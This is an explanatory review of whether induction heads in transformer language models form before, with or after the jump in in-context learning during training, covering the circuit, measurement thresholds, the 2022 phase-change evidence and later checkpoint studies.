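# Induction heads and in-context learning: do mechanism and behavior emerge together in training?

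## Induction heads, in-context learning and the question of which comes first

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. In-context learning is a model's broader ability to use earlier tokens in its input to predict later ones better, with no change to its weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described induction heads in very small models. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that the heads form in the same short window of training in which in-context learning abruptly improves. It proposed that the heads might account for most in-context learning, in large models as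 well as small ones.

The coincidence bears on the more general question of whether neural networks form the internal structure for an ability before they show the behavior. In other cases, such as grokking (a network's sudden jump from chance to perfect performance on new examples), researchers have found internal structure well before the behavior it supports. Induction heads look like an exception, but whether they are one depends a good deal on what counts as internal structure and where one sets the thresholds.

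### The circuit, step by step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one.

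Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its results back in, and the model converts the final vector into logits, the scores from which it computes probabilities. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one position to another. A head compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each earlier position, and the closeness of the match determines how much attention the earlier position gets. The head then takes information from the positions it attends to and adds it to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, because one set of weights determines where a head attends and another determines what it moves.

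The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again. The tokenizer in Olsson and colleagues' experiments splits "Dursley" into several pieces, starting with "D", so the model has to predict "D" after the later "Mrs".

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "D", it attends to "Mrs" and writes information about "Mrs" into the residual stream at "D". The vector at that position then encodes both the current token, "D", and the previous token, "Mrs".

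In the later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. It reads its keys from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each earlier position represents the token before that position. The key at "D" represents "Mrs", which matches the query, so the head attends to "D" rather than to the earlier "Mrs", whose key represents the token before it.

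In the last step, the induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to into the residual stream at the second "Mrs", in a form that raises the logit of "D". Once "D" is in the text, the same procedure supplies the next piece of the name.

Write $x_j$ for the token at position $j$ and let $i$ be the current position. The induction head's attention score from $i$ to $j$ is then roughly

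$$s(i,j) = q(x_i)\cdot k(x_{j-1}),$$

which is large when $x_{j-1} = x_i$, and the head's output raises the logit of $x_j$. The identity of $x_j$ plays almost no part in where the head attends, but it determines what the head outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its keys.

The rule doesn't require knowing who Mrs Dursley is, and it works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. The same rule also causes errors. When the passage first mentions "Mrs Potter", a model with induction heads gives too much probability to "D" after "Mrs", and its loss on the first token of "Potter" is higher than before the heads formed.

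In trained two-layer models, this scheme describes the previous-token head well and the induction head only partly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, tested it in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule of matching one token recovered about 65 percent, and also allowing matches on two tokens in a row raised that to about 75 percent. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes along their position, and the later head attends to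 the position after that.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a standard one-layer model, the key at a position comes only from the token there and its place in the text. The attention score from the second "Mrs" to "D" can depend on those two tokens but not on the token before "D", because no earlier head has written information about that token to the position of "D".

One-layer models can use a cruder method. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer model with only attention heads amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current one together change the odds of the next. Many of these are copying rules. If "D" often follows "Mrs" in the training data, a head can learn to attend from "Mrs" to any "D" in the context and raise its probability. The method relies on statistics stored in the weights, so it fails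 on a sequence of random tokens, where those statistics are useless. It also produces odd errors, because the model stores each pattern in two separate factors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved the limitation mathematically. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that came after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision. It can solve the task on inputs of length $n$ only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

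The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob holds an index between 1 and $k$, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. Alice does not know which bit he needs, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long. Sanford and his coauthors encode this problem as an input to the transformer. Alice's bits occupy every second place in a sequence, Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct output at the end is Bob's bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average in which Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens contribute separate terms. Alice can add up her terms and send Bob the totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. If the transformer solves the task, that message must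 be at least $k$ bits long, and since $n = 2k+1$, the bound follows.

The theorem shows that a compact solution needs composition across layers, which is why it is interesting to measure when the separate parts form. It does not rule out a one-layer model that grows with its input. Because it concerns only what a set of weights can express, it has no bearing on the order in which training builds the parts of a two-layer solution.

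The term "induction head" has two meanings. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of explicit constructions, uses it for the task, defined as a function from input sequences to output sequences. The training studies use it for a component of the model and call the pair of heads together the induction circuit. The two meanings need to be kept separate when asking whether the mechanism precedes the behavior.

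### Measuring the behavior and the head

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring in-context learning. The one they adopt follows the loss along the length of a text. Their in-context learning score compares the 50th token with the 500th, averaged over many texts:

$$\text{score} = \text{Loss}(50) - \text{Loss}(500).$$

They write the subtraction in both orders. In the order used here, a higher score means the model gains more from context. A score of 0.4 nats, about the level they found after the jump, means the model gives the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, comparing geometric means.

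They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Their test samples are 512 tokens long, and the language and type of document are already clear by the 50th token. Other positions gave similar results. Still, the score omits everything a model learns from the first fifty tokens, which is a lot, since most of the advantage of large models over small ones appears within the first ten. Because the score is a difference, it also doesn't change if a model improves by the same amount at both positions.

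The other measure is few-shot accuracy. The model sees a few worked examples of a task in its prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and is scored on how often it completes a new case correctly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses few-shot accuracy as its main measure and reports the loss difference separately, for comparison with earlier work. Separating them is sensible because a model can improve its loss difference by repeating names and phrases without being able to translate anything. Accuracy also typically counts only the model's top answer, so the probability of the correct answer may rise for some time before accuracy does. In-context learning can therefore seem to appear at different points in the same training run, depending on the measure.

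The usual measure of the head itself is the prefix-matching score. Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, repeat the sequence four times and run the model on the result. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes from each token to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier repeats. A head that attended only to those positions would score 1. Using random tokens rules out the cruder copying that one-layer models do, because no stored statistic can make one random continuation more likely than another.

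An induction head must have a high prefix-matching score, but Olsson and colleagues also require copying, meaning that the head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. They score copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their largest model, which has 40 layers, a head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, while a head involved in translating between English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Some heads in their larger models match prefixes well but have negative copying scores, so they are not induction heads by this definition.

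The prefix-matching score also becomes high only after most of the circuit has formed. To score well on random tokens, a head needs information about preceding tokens in its keys, and in the small models this requires a working previous-token head. A study that uses the score as its only internal measure is therefore unlikely to detect the circuit's parts separately.

### Lead time

If researchers save checkpoints (copies of the model at successive points in training), they can compute both kinds of measure at each one and compare the dates. The lead time is

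$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{behavior}} - t_{\text{internal}},$$

where $t_{\text{internal}}$ is the point in training at which an internal measure first crosses its threshold, and $t_{\text{behavior}}$ is the point at which a behavioral measure first crosses its own. A positive lead time means that the internal change came first.

The measured lead time depends on both thresholds and can even change sign when they change. Suppose that in a training run, the best head's prefix-matching score rises linearly from 0 at step 1,000 to 0.8 at step 1,800, while the in-context learning score rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.4 nats over the same steps. With thresholds of 0.2 for the head and 0.3 nats for the behavior, the head crosses at step 1,200 and the behavior at about step 1,533, so the head leads by about 333 steps. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2 nats in the same run, the behavior crosses at about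 step 1,267 and the head at step 1,600, so the head trails by about 333 steps. A claim about lead time therefore needs some justification for the thresholds, or evidence that the order holds across a range of them.

Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely the order can be determined. If induction heads and in-context learning emerge much less than one checkpoint interval apart, they will appear to emerge at the same time.

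Terminology can also obscure whether induction heads or in-context learning comes first. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats the formation of the heads as an event at a specific point in training, and reports that a simple equation in batch size and context size predicts that point regardless of model size. The paper uses "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably, which is harmless in a study of when the heads form. But Olsson and colleagues also use "phase change" for the jump in in-context learning. When one term covers both the internal event and the behavioral one, the description leaves out any interval between them.

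### What "internal" can mean

Claims that something internal came first can refer to three quite different things.

The weakest is information that a probe can read. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from a model's activations, such as the identity of the previous token. Its success shows that the information is present in a form the probe can use, but not that the model uses it.

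A stronger sense refers to a part of a circuit that does a specific job the eventual behavior will need. For induction, these parts include the previous-token head, the matching of query to key, and the copying. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identifies three subcircuits whose interaction drives the head to form in small models trained on synthetic data.

The strongest sense is a complete working circuit, with every part in place and connected, which produces the continuation when one runs it.

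The choice among these largely determines the answer. Some parts of the induction circuit exist even in models that never form one. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads to a significant degree, and they also describe a one-layer head that attends either to the current token or to the one before it. If a generic copying head counts as internal structure for induction, internal structure will almost always come first, and finding that it does tells us very little. At the other extreme, a complete circuit strong enough to affect the output will improve predictions on repeated text as soon as it exists, so it would be rather strange to require that it appear long before its simplest behavior. A weak circuit, however, could still take time to produce a visible change in an average over all kinds of text.

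*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) explicitly keeps these kinds of evidence apart. It follows a model that learns to answer questions by chaining facts together. At one point in training, when the model's accuracy on new two-step questions was only 2.5 percent, an internal measure sensitive to the content of the question stood at 93.25, above its control's 88.5 and a threshold of 89.5 set in advance. The paper allows only a narrow reading of this result and does not combine it with separate probe results into one notion of an internal signal. The same separation is useful for induction heads, because a previous-token head, a readable trace of the previous token and a finished induction circuit could each appear at a different point in training.

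### Two readings of the coincidence

The general claim that representations precede behavior can mean that, for every ability a network acquires in training, the relevant internal structure crosses its threshold first, or only that this usually happens. One genuine counterexample would refute the universal version, but even a few would do little damage to the weaker one. There is at least one other candidate counterexample. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent's internal representations of two concepts relevant to planning emerge concurrently with its ability to perform better when given extra computation. The checkpoints are a million steps of experience apart, however, so the representations could still have emerged first by less than that interval.

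If defenders of the universal claim can choose the internal measure after seeing the data, they can nearly always find one that changed early. To make the claim testable, they have to name the structure beforehand and explain why the behavior requires it.

On the counterexample reading, induction heads are a case where a mechanism and its behavior emerge together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) states a version of this as a hypothesis to test, attributing it to Olsson and colleagues: a model reaches low loss on an in-context learning task at the same time as an induction head emerges. If the reading is right, the lead time between the head and the in-context learning score should stay near zero as researchers save checkpoints more often. Measures of the mechanism's parts, previous-token attention and matching, should also rise in the same window as the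 behavior, and anything present earlier should be generic, like the copying that one-layer models also do.

On the collapsed-lead reading, internal structure still comes before behavior, but the order is hard to see because one circuit carries the behavior and its parts depend on one another. A previous-token head does not help continue a pattern until a later head reads its output, and a match does not change the prediction unless it leads to copying. Each part therefore reduces loss only a little while the others are missing. Once all the parts exist in weak form, improving any one makes the others more useful, and the whole circuit finishes forming quickly. This reading predicts a short but repeatable lead for at least one part, visible with closely spaced checkpoints and a separate measure for each part. It also predicts that a model given one part ready-made should learn the rest sooner,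 and that leads should be longer for abilities whose parts are useful by themselves or that draw on many circuits.

Much of the obvious evidence fits both readings equally well. Under either one, the finished heads and the improved score should appear close together, and a change to the model that delays the heads should also delay the score. Both readings also depend on the heads producing a large share of the improvement, which is a separate empirical question. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may first learn to compose its layers at this point, making induction heads and several other mechanisms possible together. In that case the shared timing would tell us little about the interval between any one mechanism and the behavior it supports. Evidence about the circuit's components could distinguish the two readings. If the previous-token head reliably strengthens before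 the in-context learning score moves, and the later jump depends on it, that would count against the counterexample reading. If even close measurement shows every component specific to the circuit forming in the same window as the jump, that would count against the collapsed-lead reading, because the mechanism would have no lead.

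## The 2022 observation that both appear in one window of training

Most of what researchers say about induction heads and in-context learning emerging together is based on one set of training records. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training and took the same basic measurements at each saved checkpoint. Twelve were small models of one to six layers, trained for the study. Six of these had only attention heads, and six also had MLP layers, the part of an ordinary transformer that processes each position on its own. Another six were full-scale models that Anthropic was already using for other projects, ranging from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The rest were versions of the small models trained on a different dataset or were part of an experiment with an altered architecture.

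In the models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then barely changed. Olsson and colleagues put the rise somewhat earlier for the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. In the large models, it comes perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the way through training. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75 percent of the final score forms in this window, which they call the phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

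### Four changes

The jump in the score does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Olsson and colleagues also plotted how fast the loss falls as the context gets longer, at each point in training. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving around the 50th token, but afterward it kept falling beyond that point.

The scoring does not obviously explain the abruptness either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, discusses the argument that some abilities appear suddenly because they are measured with all-or-nothing metrics such as exact-match accuracy. The in-context learning score is a difference between two average losses, so it has no such step.

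Olsson and colleagues computed a prefix-matching score for each attention head at each checkpoint. In the models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly in the same window as the jump in the in-context learning score.

The ordinary loss curve also has a small bump. Loss usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but here the fall steepens for a while before slowing again. Olsson and colleagues say this happens only once in training, although one of their six-layer models also had an unexplained spike. The loss averages over many thousands of tokens of every kind, so a model can learn arithmetic without visibly changing it. A visible bump therefore means that a great many predictions changed at about the same time. The bump is also where the loss curves of the deeper small models first diverge from the one-layer model's. However, Barez and colleagues point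 out that most transitions are too small to appear in the loss curve, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out a transition.

The remaining change is in which predictions improve. Olsson and colleagues took one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on each token at every checkpoint, producing a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which such lists vary most, to reduce each list to a point on a plane. Successive checkpoints trace a path across the plane, and in the deeper models the path turns sharply during the window because training began to improve a different mix of predictions.

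Unlike the deeper models, the one-layer models form no induction heads, their in-context learning score never rises much, their loss curve has no bump, and their path has no turn. This would be expected if the improvement needs an induction circuit, which a standard one-layer model cannot form. But one-layer models may differ from deeper ones in many other ways, and Olsson and colleagues call the comparison "pretty weak evidence".

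The plots mark the phase change with a colored band. Olsson and colleagues set the edges of the band using the rate of change of the in-context learning score, so the score jumps inside the band by construction. The finding is that the other three changes also occur there.

### Two tokens from *Harry Potter*

To get an idea of what the models were learning, Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences were in repeated text. They then plotted the loss on two tokens throughout training.

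During the phase change, the loss dropped sharply on "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the passage. The loss rose on the first token of "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

The mistake over "Mrs Potter" is quite good evidence that the induction rule had begun to affect predictions on natural text, and better evidence than the success with "leys". Many kinds of improvement in using context would help a model finish a name it has already seen. It is harder to see why a general improvement would make the model worse at "Potter", whereas a head that looks up what followed "Mrs" last time will make exactly this error. But this is only one passage, which Olsson and colleagues call "anecdata", and we cannot tell from two tokens how much of the overall gain comes from copying. Removing the heads, as they did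 in the small models, is a better test of that.

### Other explanations for the shared timing

Olsson and colleagues rate the co-occurrence as medium-strength, correlational evidence both that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. Their main argument for a causal connection is that two sharp transitions would be very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. That seems right, but the models are not fully independent. Each had a single training run, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The small and full-scale models also both had a context length of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per step early in training.

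Later work suggests that such settings largely determine when the heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fitted the number of training updates before the heads emerge, $U$, to the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and the context size $C$:

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by about a third, and doubling the batch size cuts it by a little under a quarter. Models that share a batch and context size should therefore form induction heads after about the same number of updates, regardless of model size. If these settings also determine when the in-context learning score changes, then two changes that coincide in one model will probably coincide in the others, whatever the reason. Later matches therefore add much less evidence than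 early ones. Models with widely different batch and context sizes would provide a stronger test.

There is less reason for the narrower worry that the timing was an accident of one training run or one dataset. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* repeated six combinations of batch and context size with three random seeds each, and the heads emerged at very similar points across seeds. Olsson and colleagues also trained a set of small models only on internet books and saw the phase change develop in the same way, so it cannot depend on a peculiar stretch of the original data.

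A scheduled change in the training settings could also have caused all of these changes at once. Olsson and colleagues found no schedule change that matched the phase change. In the small models, they reduced weight decay (a pressure that keeps the weights small) only at about 5 billion tokens, well after the window of 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still ramping up during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window. But the ramp is probably not the whole explanation, because the one-layer models had the same ramp and no phase change.

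Olsson and colleagues raise a possible common cause that is harder to dismiss, which is that models learn to compose layers in general. The exception of one-layer models doesn't rule this out, since they lack every mechanism that needs two layers. The possibility is most serious for large models, which have many more heads that could combine in other ways. Above some size, these combinations could together contribute more to the improvement than induction heads do. The smeared-key experiment, which changes the architecture to make induction possible within a single layer, provides more direct evidence.

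The flat score after the window can also mislead, because equal drops in loss at the 50th and 500th tokens leave it unchanged. Olsson and colleagues think the same 0.4-nat gain is probably harder to achieve from a better starting point, so mechanisms that form later may contribute to it. They have no explanation for why the score is nearly the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, or why it is nearly the same soon after the phase change and much later.

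Later studies found that the heads keep changing. In an ordinarily trained model examined in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), 12 of the 128 attention heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80 percent early in training, and those scores then decayed. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that some heads begin with high induction scores, which fall as the heads become function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. A constant in-context learning score is therefore not evidence that the same heads produce it throughout training. Olsson and colleagues accordingly consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, and the phase change is what matters for the question of timing.

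### The objection from definition

A more basic objection is that the coincidence follows from Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. Its two requirements, prefix matching and copying, both concern what a head does on repeated random tokens. They chose this kind of test because the weights of large models with MLP layers are too hard to analyze directly. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions*, an essay on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, calls the definition "clearly behavioral". Elhage and colleagues' earlier account instead specified how two heads combine to do the copying.

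A head normally passes the test only once the circuit is complete, and by then the model has what it needs to continue a repeated pattern. Finding that models with induction heads can copy would therefore reveal nothing new. A researcher who dates the mechanism by this test would also be unlikely to find it much earlier than copying, even if its parts had been in place for a long time.

Three facts limit the objection.

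The training curves plot only prefix matching, and a high prefix-matching score does not guarantee copying. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, copying accuracy on random sequences rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score.

Olsson and colleagues also use a measure that does not involve repeated text. For each head above the first layer, they calculate from the model's weights how strongly it matches the current token against information that earlier heads have moved. Earlier heads count for more if they attend more to the previous token. In the small attention-only models, the result agrees well with the prefix-matching score, which suggests that the score identifies the two-head circuit in those models rather than some other way of copying. But this measure also depends on both heads being in place, so it cannot show when each one formed.

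The in-context learning score measures a gain on natural text, not the copying of random tokens, and the definition of an induction head does not fix the size of that gain. The definition does imply some gain because, as Olsson and colleagues argue, a head that looks up earlier continuations has more to look up as the context grows, so it should help more with later tokens. How much it helps depends on how often real text repeats itself, how often the repetition continues in the same way, and whether the model could have predicted the token anyway. The score rose by about a quarter of a nat or more when the heads formed. This is an empirical finding, since the definition would also have allowed a rise of only a hundredth of a nat, with most in-context learning arriving at some other time.

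*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher with six months of interpretability work at Redwood Research, supports this reply but also complicates it. Random sequences lack almost everything a head could use in ordinary text, so induction is one of the few strategies left. A head may therefore do something more elaborate on natural text and fall back on induction only when nothing else works, which makes the link between the test and the natural-text score even less a matter of definition. Other heads may use context but fail the test. The discussion below the essay mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but score low as induction heads. If heads like these formed during the phase change, they would not show up in the prefix-matching curves, and the common-cause explanation would become more plausible.

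### What the shared window shows about order

Induction heads and in-context learning could emerge in either order within the same window. The small models have 200 checkpoints, one about every 50 million tokens, so around 40 fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens. These should be close enough together to detect whether one led the other by a few hundred million tokens. But Olsson and colleagues were not trying to measure a lead. They report that the heads form during "exactly the same window" as in-context learning, without saying when each crosses a threshold.

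In the full-scale models, the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the heads formed before the score jumped. Each model has 14 or 15 checkpoints, mostly at step counts that double each time. One falls at 2.15 billion tokens, and in all but the two largest models the next two fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore contains only one checkpoint. If the heads formed at 2.3 billion tokens and the score jumped at 4.2 billion, both changes would first appear at the same checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that coincidence is weaker evidence when there are only 15 points in time.

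Widely spaced checkpoints still make it hard to see when induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* notes that the first checkpoint of the publicly available OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see the heads form. It found only one public family, Pythia, with early enough checkpoints. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), the regular checkpoints of the main training runs also do not resolve the earliest induction-head transition.

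In the small models in the 2022 records, complete induction heads are not present for billions of tokens before the in-context learning score jumps, nor does the score jump long before the heads form. This counts against any version of the general claim that requires a complete mechanism to be in place well before its behavior.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much each head attends to the previous token, but their published training curves cover only prefix matching and the weight-based measure, which both depend on the heads working together. A previous-token head that formed 500 million tokens before the jump would therefore fit those curves about as well as one that formed during it. Barez and colleagues caution that internal and behavioral transitions need not occur at the same time or be equally abrupt.

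## Later checkpoint studies that look for earlier internal signals

Later studies have looked for signals that come before the complete induction circuit. In the June 2026 preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu tracked how varied each head's output is and reports that this variety increases long before the head starts doing induction. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked previous-token heads and induction heads separately in a small model. They found that previous-token heads form first, but with a much shorter lead. This is better evidence because the circuit needs previous-token heads and the checkpoints were close together.

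### A varied output before induction

Xu examined public checkpoints of the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. For each model, Xu chose eight to ten checkpoints, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and ran each one on the same 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Every sequence contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, with filler around it, and ends with A again. A model that does induction should predict B next.

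At the final A, Xu recorded the output vector of each attention head, and stacked the 2,000 vectors for a head into a matrix with one row per sequence. The singular values of that matrix, $\sigma_i$, measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Xu's participation ratio is

$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

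The ratio measures the effective number of directions the head's output uses. A head that outputs the same vector for every sequence has a ratio of 1, and a head whose output spreads equally over 20 directions has a ratio of 20.

Selectivity is the attention a head gives to B from the final A, divided by a baseline for an ordinary position. A head with no preference for B therefore has a selectivity of about 1×. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit once its selectivity reaches 50×.

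The baseline is a little unclear. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper on the method, defines it as an equal share of attention for every position. That would cap selectivity at about 255× on these sequences, yet the paper reports a previous-token selectivity of nearly 100 million for one head. The numbers make sense if the baseline is instead the average attention that the other positions receive. Under either definition, a selectivity of 3.9× means about 1.5 percent of the head's attention goes to B, and the 50× threshold corresponds to between 16 and 20 percent.

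Xu's main example is L4·H4, a head in layer 4 of Pythia 1B and the strongest induction head in the finished model.

| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1× |
| 0.54 | 27 | 0.2× |
| 1.07 | 13 | 3.9× |
| 6.29 | 48 | 172× |
| 21 | 36 | 151× |
| 80 | 26 | 148× |
| 300 | 28 | 182× |

The ratio jumps within the first 0.54 billion tokens of training, while selectivity is not above the threshold until 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a lead of about twelvefold in tokens and reports that the ratio also rose first in the other nine heads, across the three models, that do induction at the end of training.

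### How long the lead could be

The twelvefold lead is measured between two checkpoints, and the events themselves fell somewhere between checkpoints. The ratio rose at some point between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity crossed 50× at some point between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. The true lead could therefore be anything from about twofold to about 47-fold.

The lead also depends on what counts as a raised ratio, and Xu sets no threshold for this in this analysis. L4·H4 crosses a threshold of 20 at the 0.54-billion checkpoint, but it doesn't cross 30 until 6.3 billion, the same checkpoint as selectivity, so the lead disappears at the higher threshold.

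Xu's data narrow the gap in the checkpoints. In a separate check on random variation, Xu measured the highest induction selectivity of any Pythia head at five checkpoints, including step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens). The highest selectivity at that step was already 125×. For randomly chosen target positions at the same step, the highest value was only 7.3×, so random variation does not explain the result.

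Xu doesn't name the head, but it may well have been L4·H4 or L5·H7, the two strongest at 6.3 billion tokens, with selectivities of 172× and 164×. If it was L4·H4, the gap between the two checkpoints shrinks from twelvefold to about fourfold. If it was a different head, the model had a strong induction head well before the checkpoint at which Xu first sees L4·H4 cross the threshold, so L4·H4's date is a poor guide to when the model acquired induction. Either way, Xu's estimate that Pythia's induction circuit formed at about 6 billion tokens is too late by at least a factor of three.

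Another of Xu's results might put the date earlier still. Xu reports that one of Pythia's three final induction heads had passed the 50× threshold by the checkpoint at about 0.5 billion tokens. That head can't be L4·H4, whose selectivity was 0.2× at the time. If the figure is right, an induction head already existed at the checkpoint where L4·H4's ratio first rose. But elsewhere in the paper, Xu says that no Pythia head passed the threshold before the checkpoint at about 6 billion tokens. The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction.

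The results from the other two models, OLMo and OLMoE, are inconclusive. Their earliest public checkpoints are at 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, respectively, and by Xu's count, at least one of the final induction heads in each model had already passed the threshold by then. No earlier measurement of the ratio exists for those heads, so a lead could not have been observed. Xu's more careful wording, that the ratio is elevated "at or before" the crossing, would also be true if the ratio rose at the same time as the crossing.

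### Whether the ratio has anything to do with induction

At 0.54 billion tokens, L4·H4 had a ratio of 27 even though it gave B less attention than it gave an average position. The variation in its output therefore did not come from attention to B, the token that induction requires the head to attend to. The ratio then fell by half as selectivity began to rise, which a measure of progress toward induction shouldn't do.

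Many other kinds of head would also produce a high ratio on this test. The final token, A, differs in almost every sequence, so a head that attends to the current token will write something different almost every time. In the companion paper, Xu ranked the 144 heads of a 124-million-parameter model by their ratio, summed over training. Of the top 30, 14 attended mainly to the current token, 9 to the previous token and only 5 to the induction target. In Pythia models, first-layer heads have ratios near 60 even before training, because their attention is spread over the whole sequence and the resulting mixture differs each time. Xu acknowledges the limitation and calls the summed ratio a general indicator of specialized computation that must be paired with a separate test to identify what a head is specialized for.

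The ratio also rises before quite different outcomes. Among the heads Xu plots, the lead is longest, at two to four checkpoints, in attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Previous-token heads show no lead.

Xu chose the ten heads because they were doing induction at the end of training, then looked back to see when their ratios rose, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. To know whether an early high ratio predicts induction, we would also need to know how many heads had a high ratio at 0.54 billion tokens and never became induction heads. Xu reports that in heads that did induction for a while and then stopped, the ratio rose and fell with selectivity.

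So the ratio is closer to the weakest sense of "internal", information present in a model's activations, than to a part of the circuit. An early rise might mean that the head had begun to depend on the content of the text. That may be a useful precondition for induction, but nearly everything else a head might do with that content requires it too.

### What the models could do at each checkpoint

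The participation ratio and selectivity are both internal measures, since selectivity depends on where a head attends and not on whether the model predicts B. The interval between them therefore doesn't show that the ratio changes before behavior does. Xu reports how removing heads affects the model's accuracy, but only at the checkpoint where the circuit formed and at the end of training, so there is no curve of accuracy over training to compare with the ratio.

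Removing three of Pythia's early induction heads at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint lowered its accuracy at predicting B by 10.2 percentage points. The intact model must therefore have been right at least 10.2 percent of the time at that checkpoint, compared with 4.05 percent when training finished. The heads and the behavior were both present by then, but the data cannot show which came first.

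The finished model does worse, which is odd and should make us cautious about using top-choice accuracy to determine when the behavior emerges. In one of the companion paper's control experiments, removing a random set of heads from the finished Pythia model raised its accuracy from 4 percent to 36 percent. Eight other random sets gave an average of 8 percent, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation. A model can apparently have much of the machinery for copying and still rarely make B its first choice, because other heads promote a different answer.

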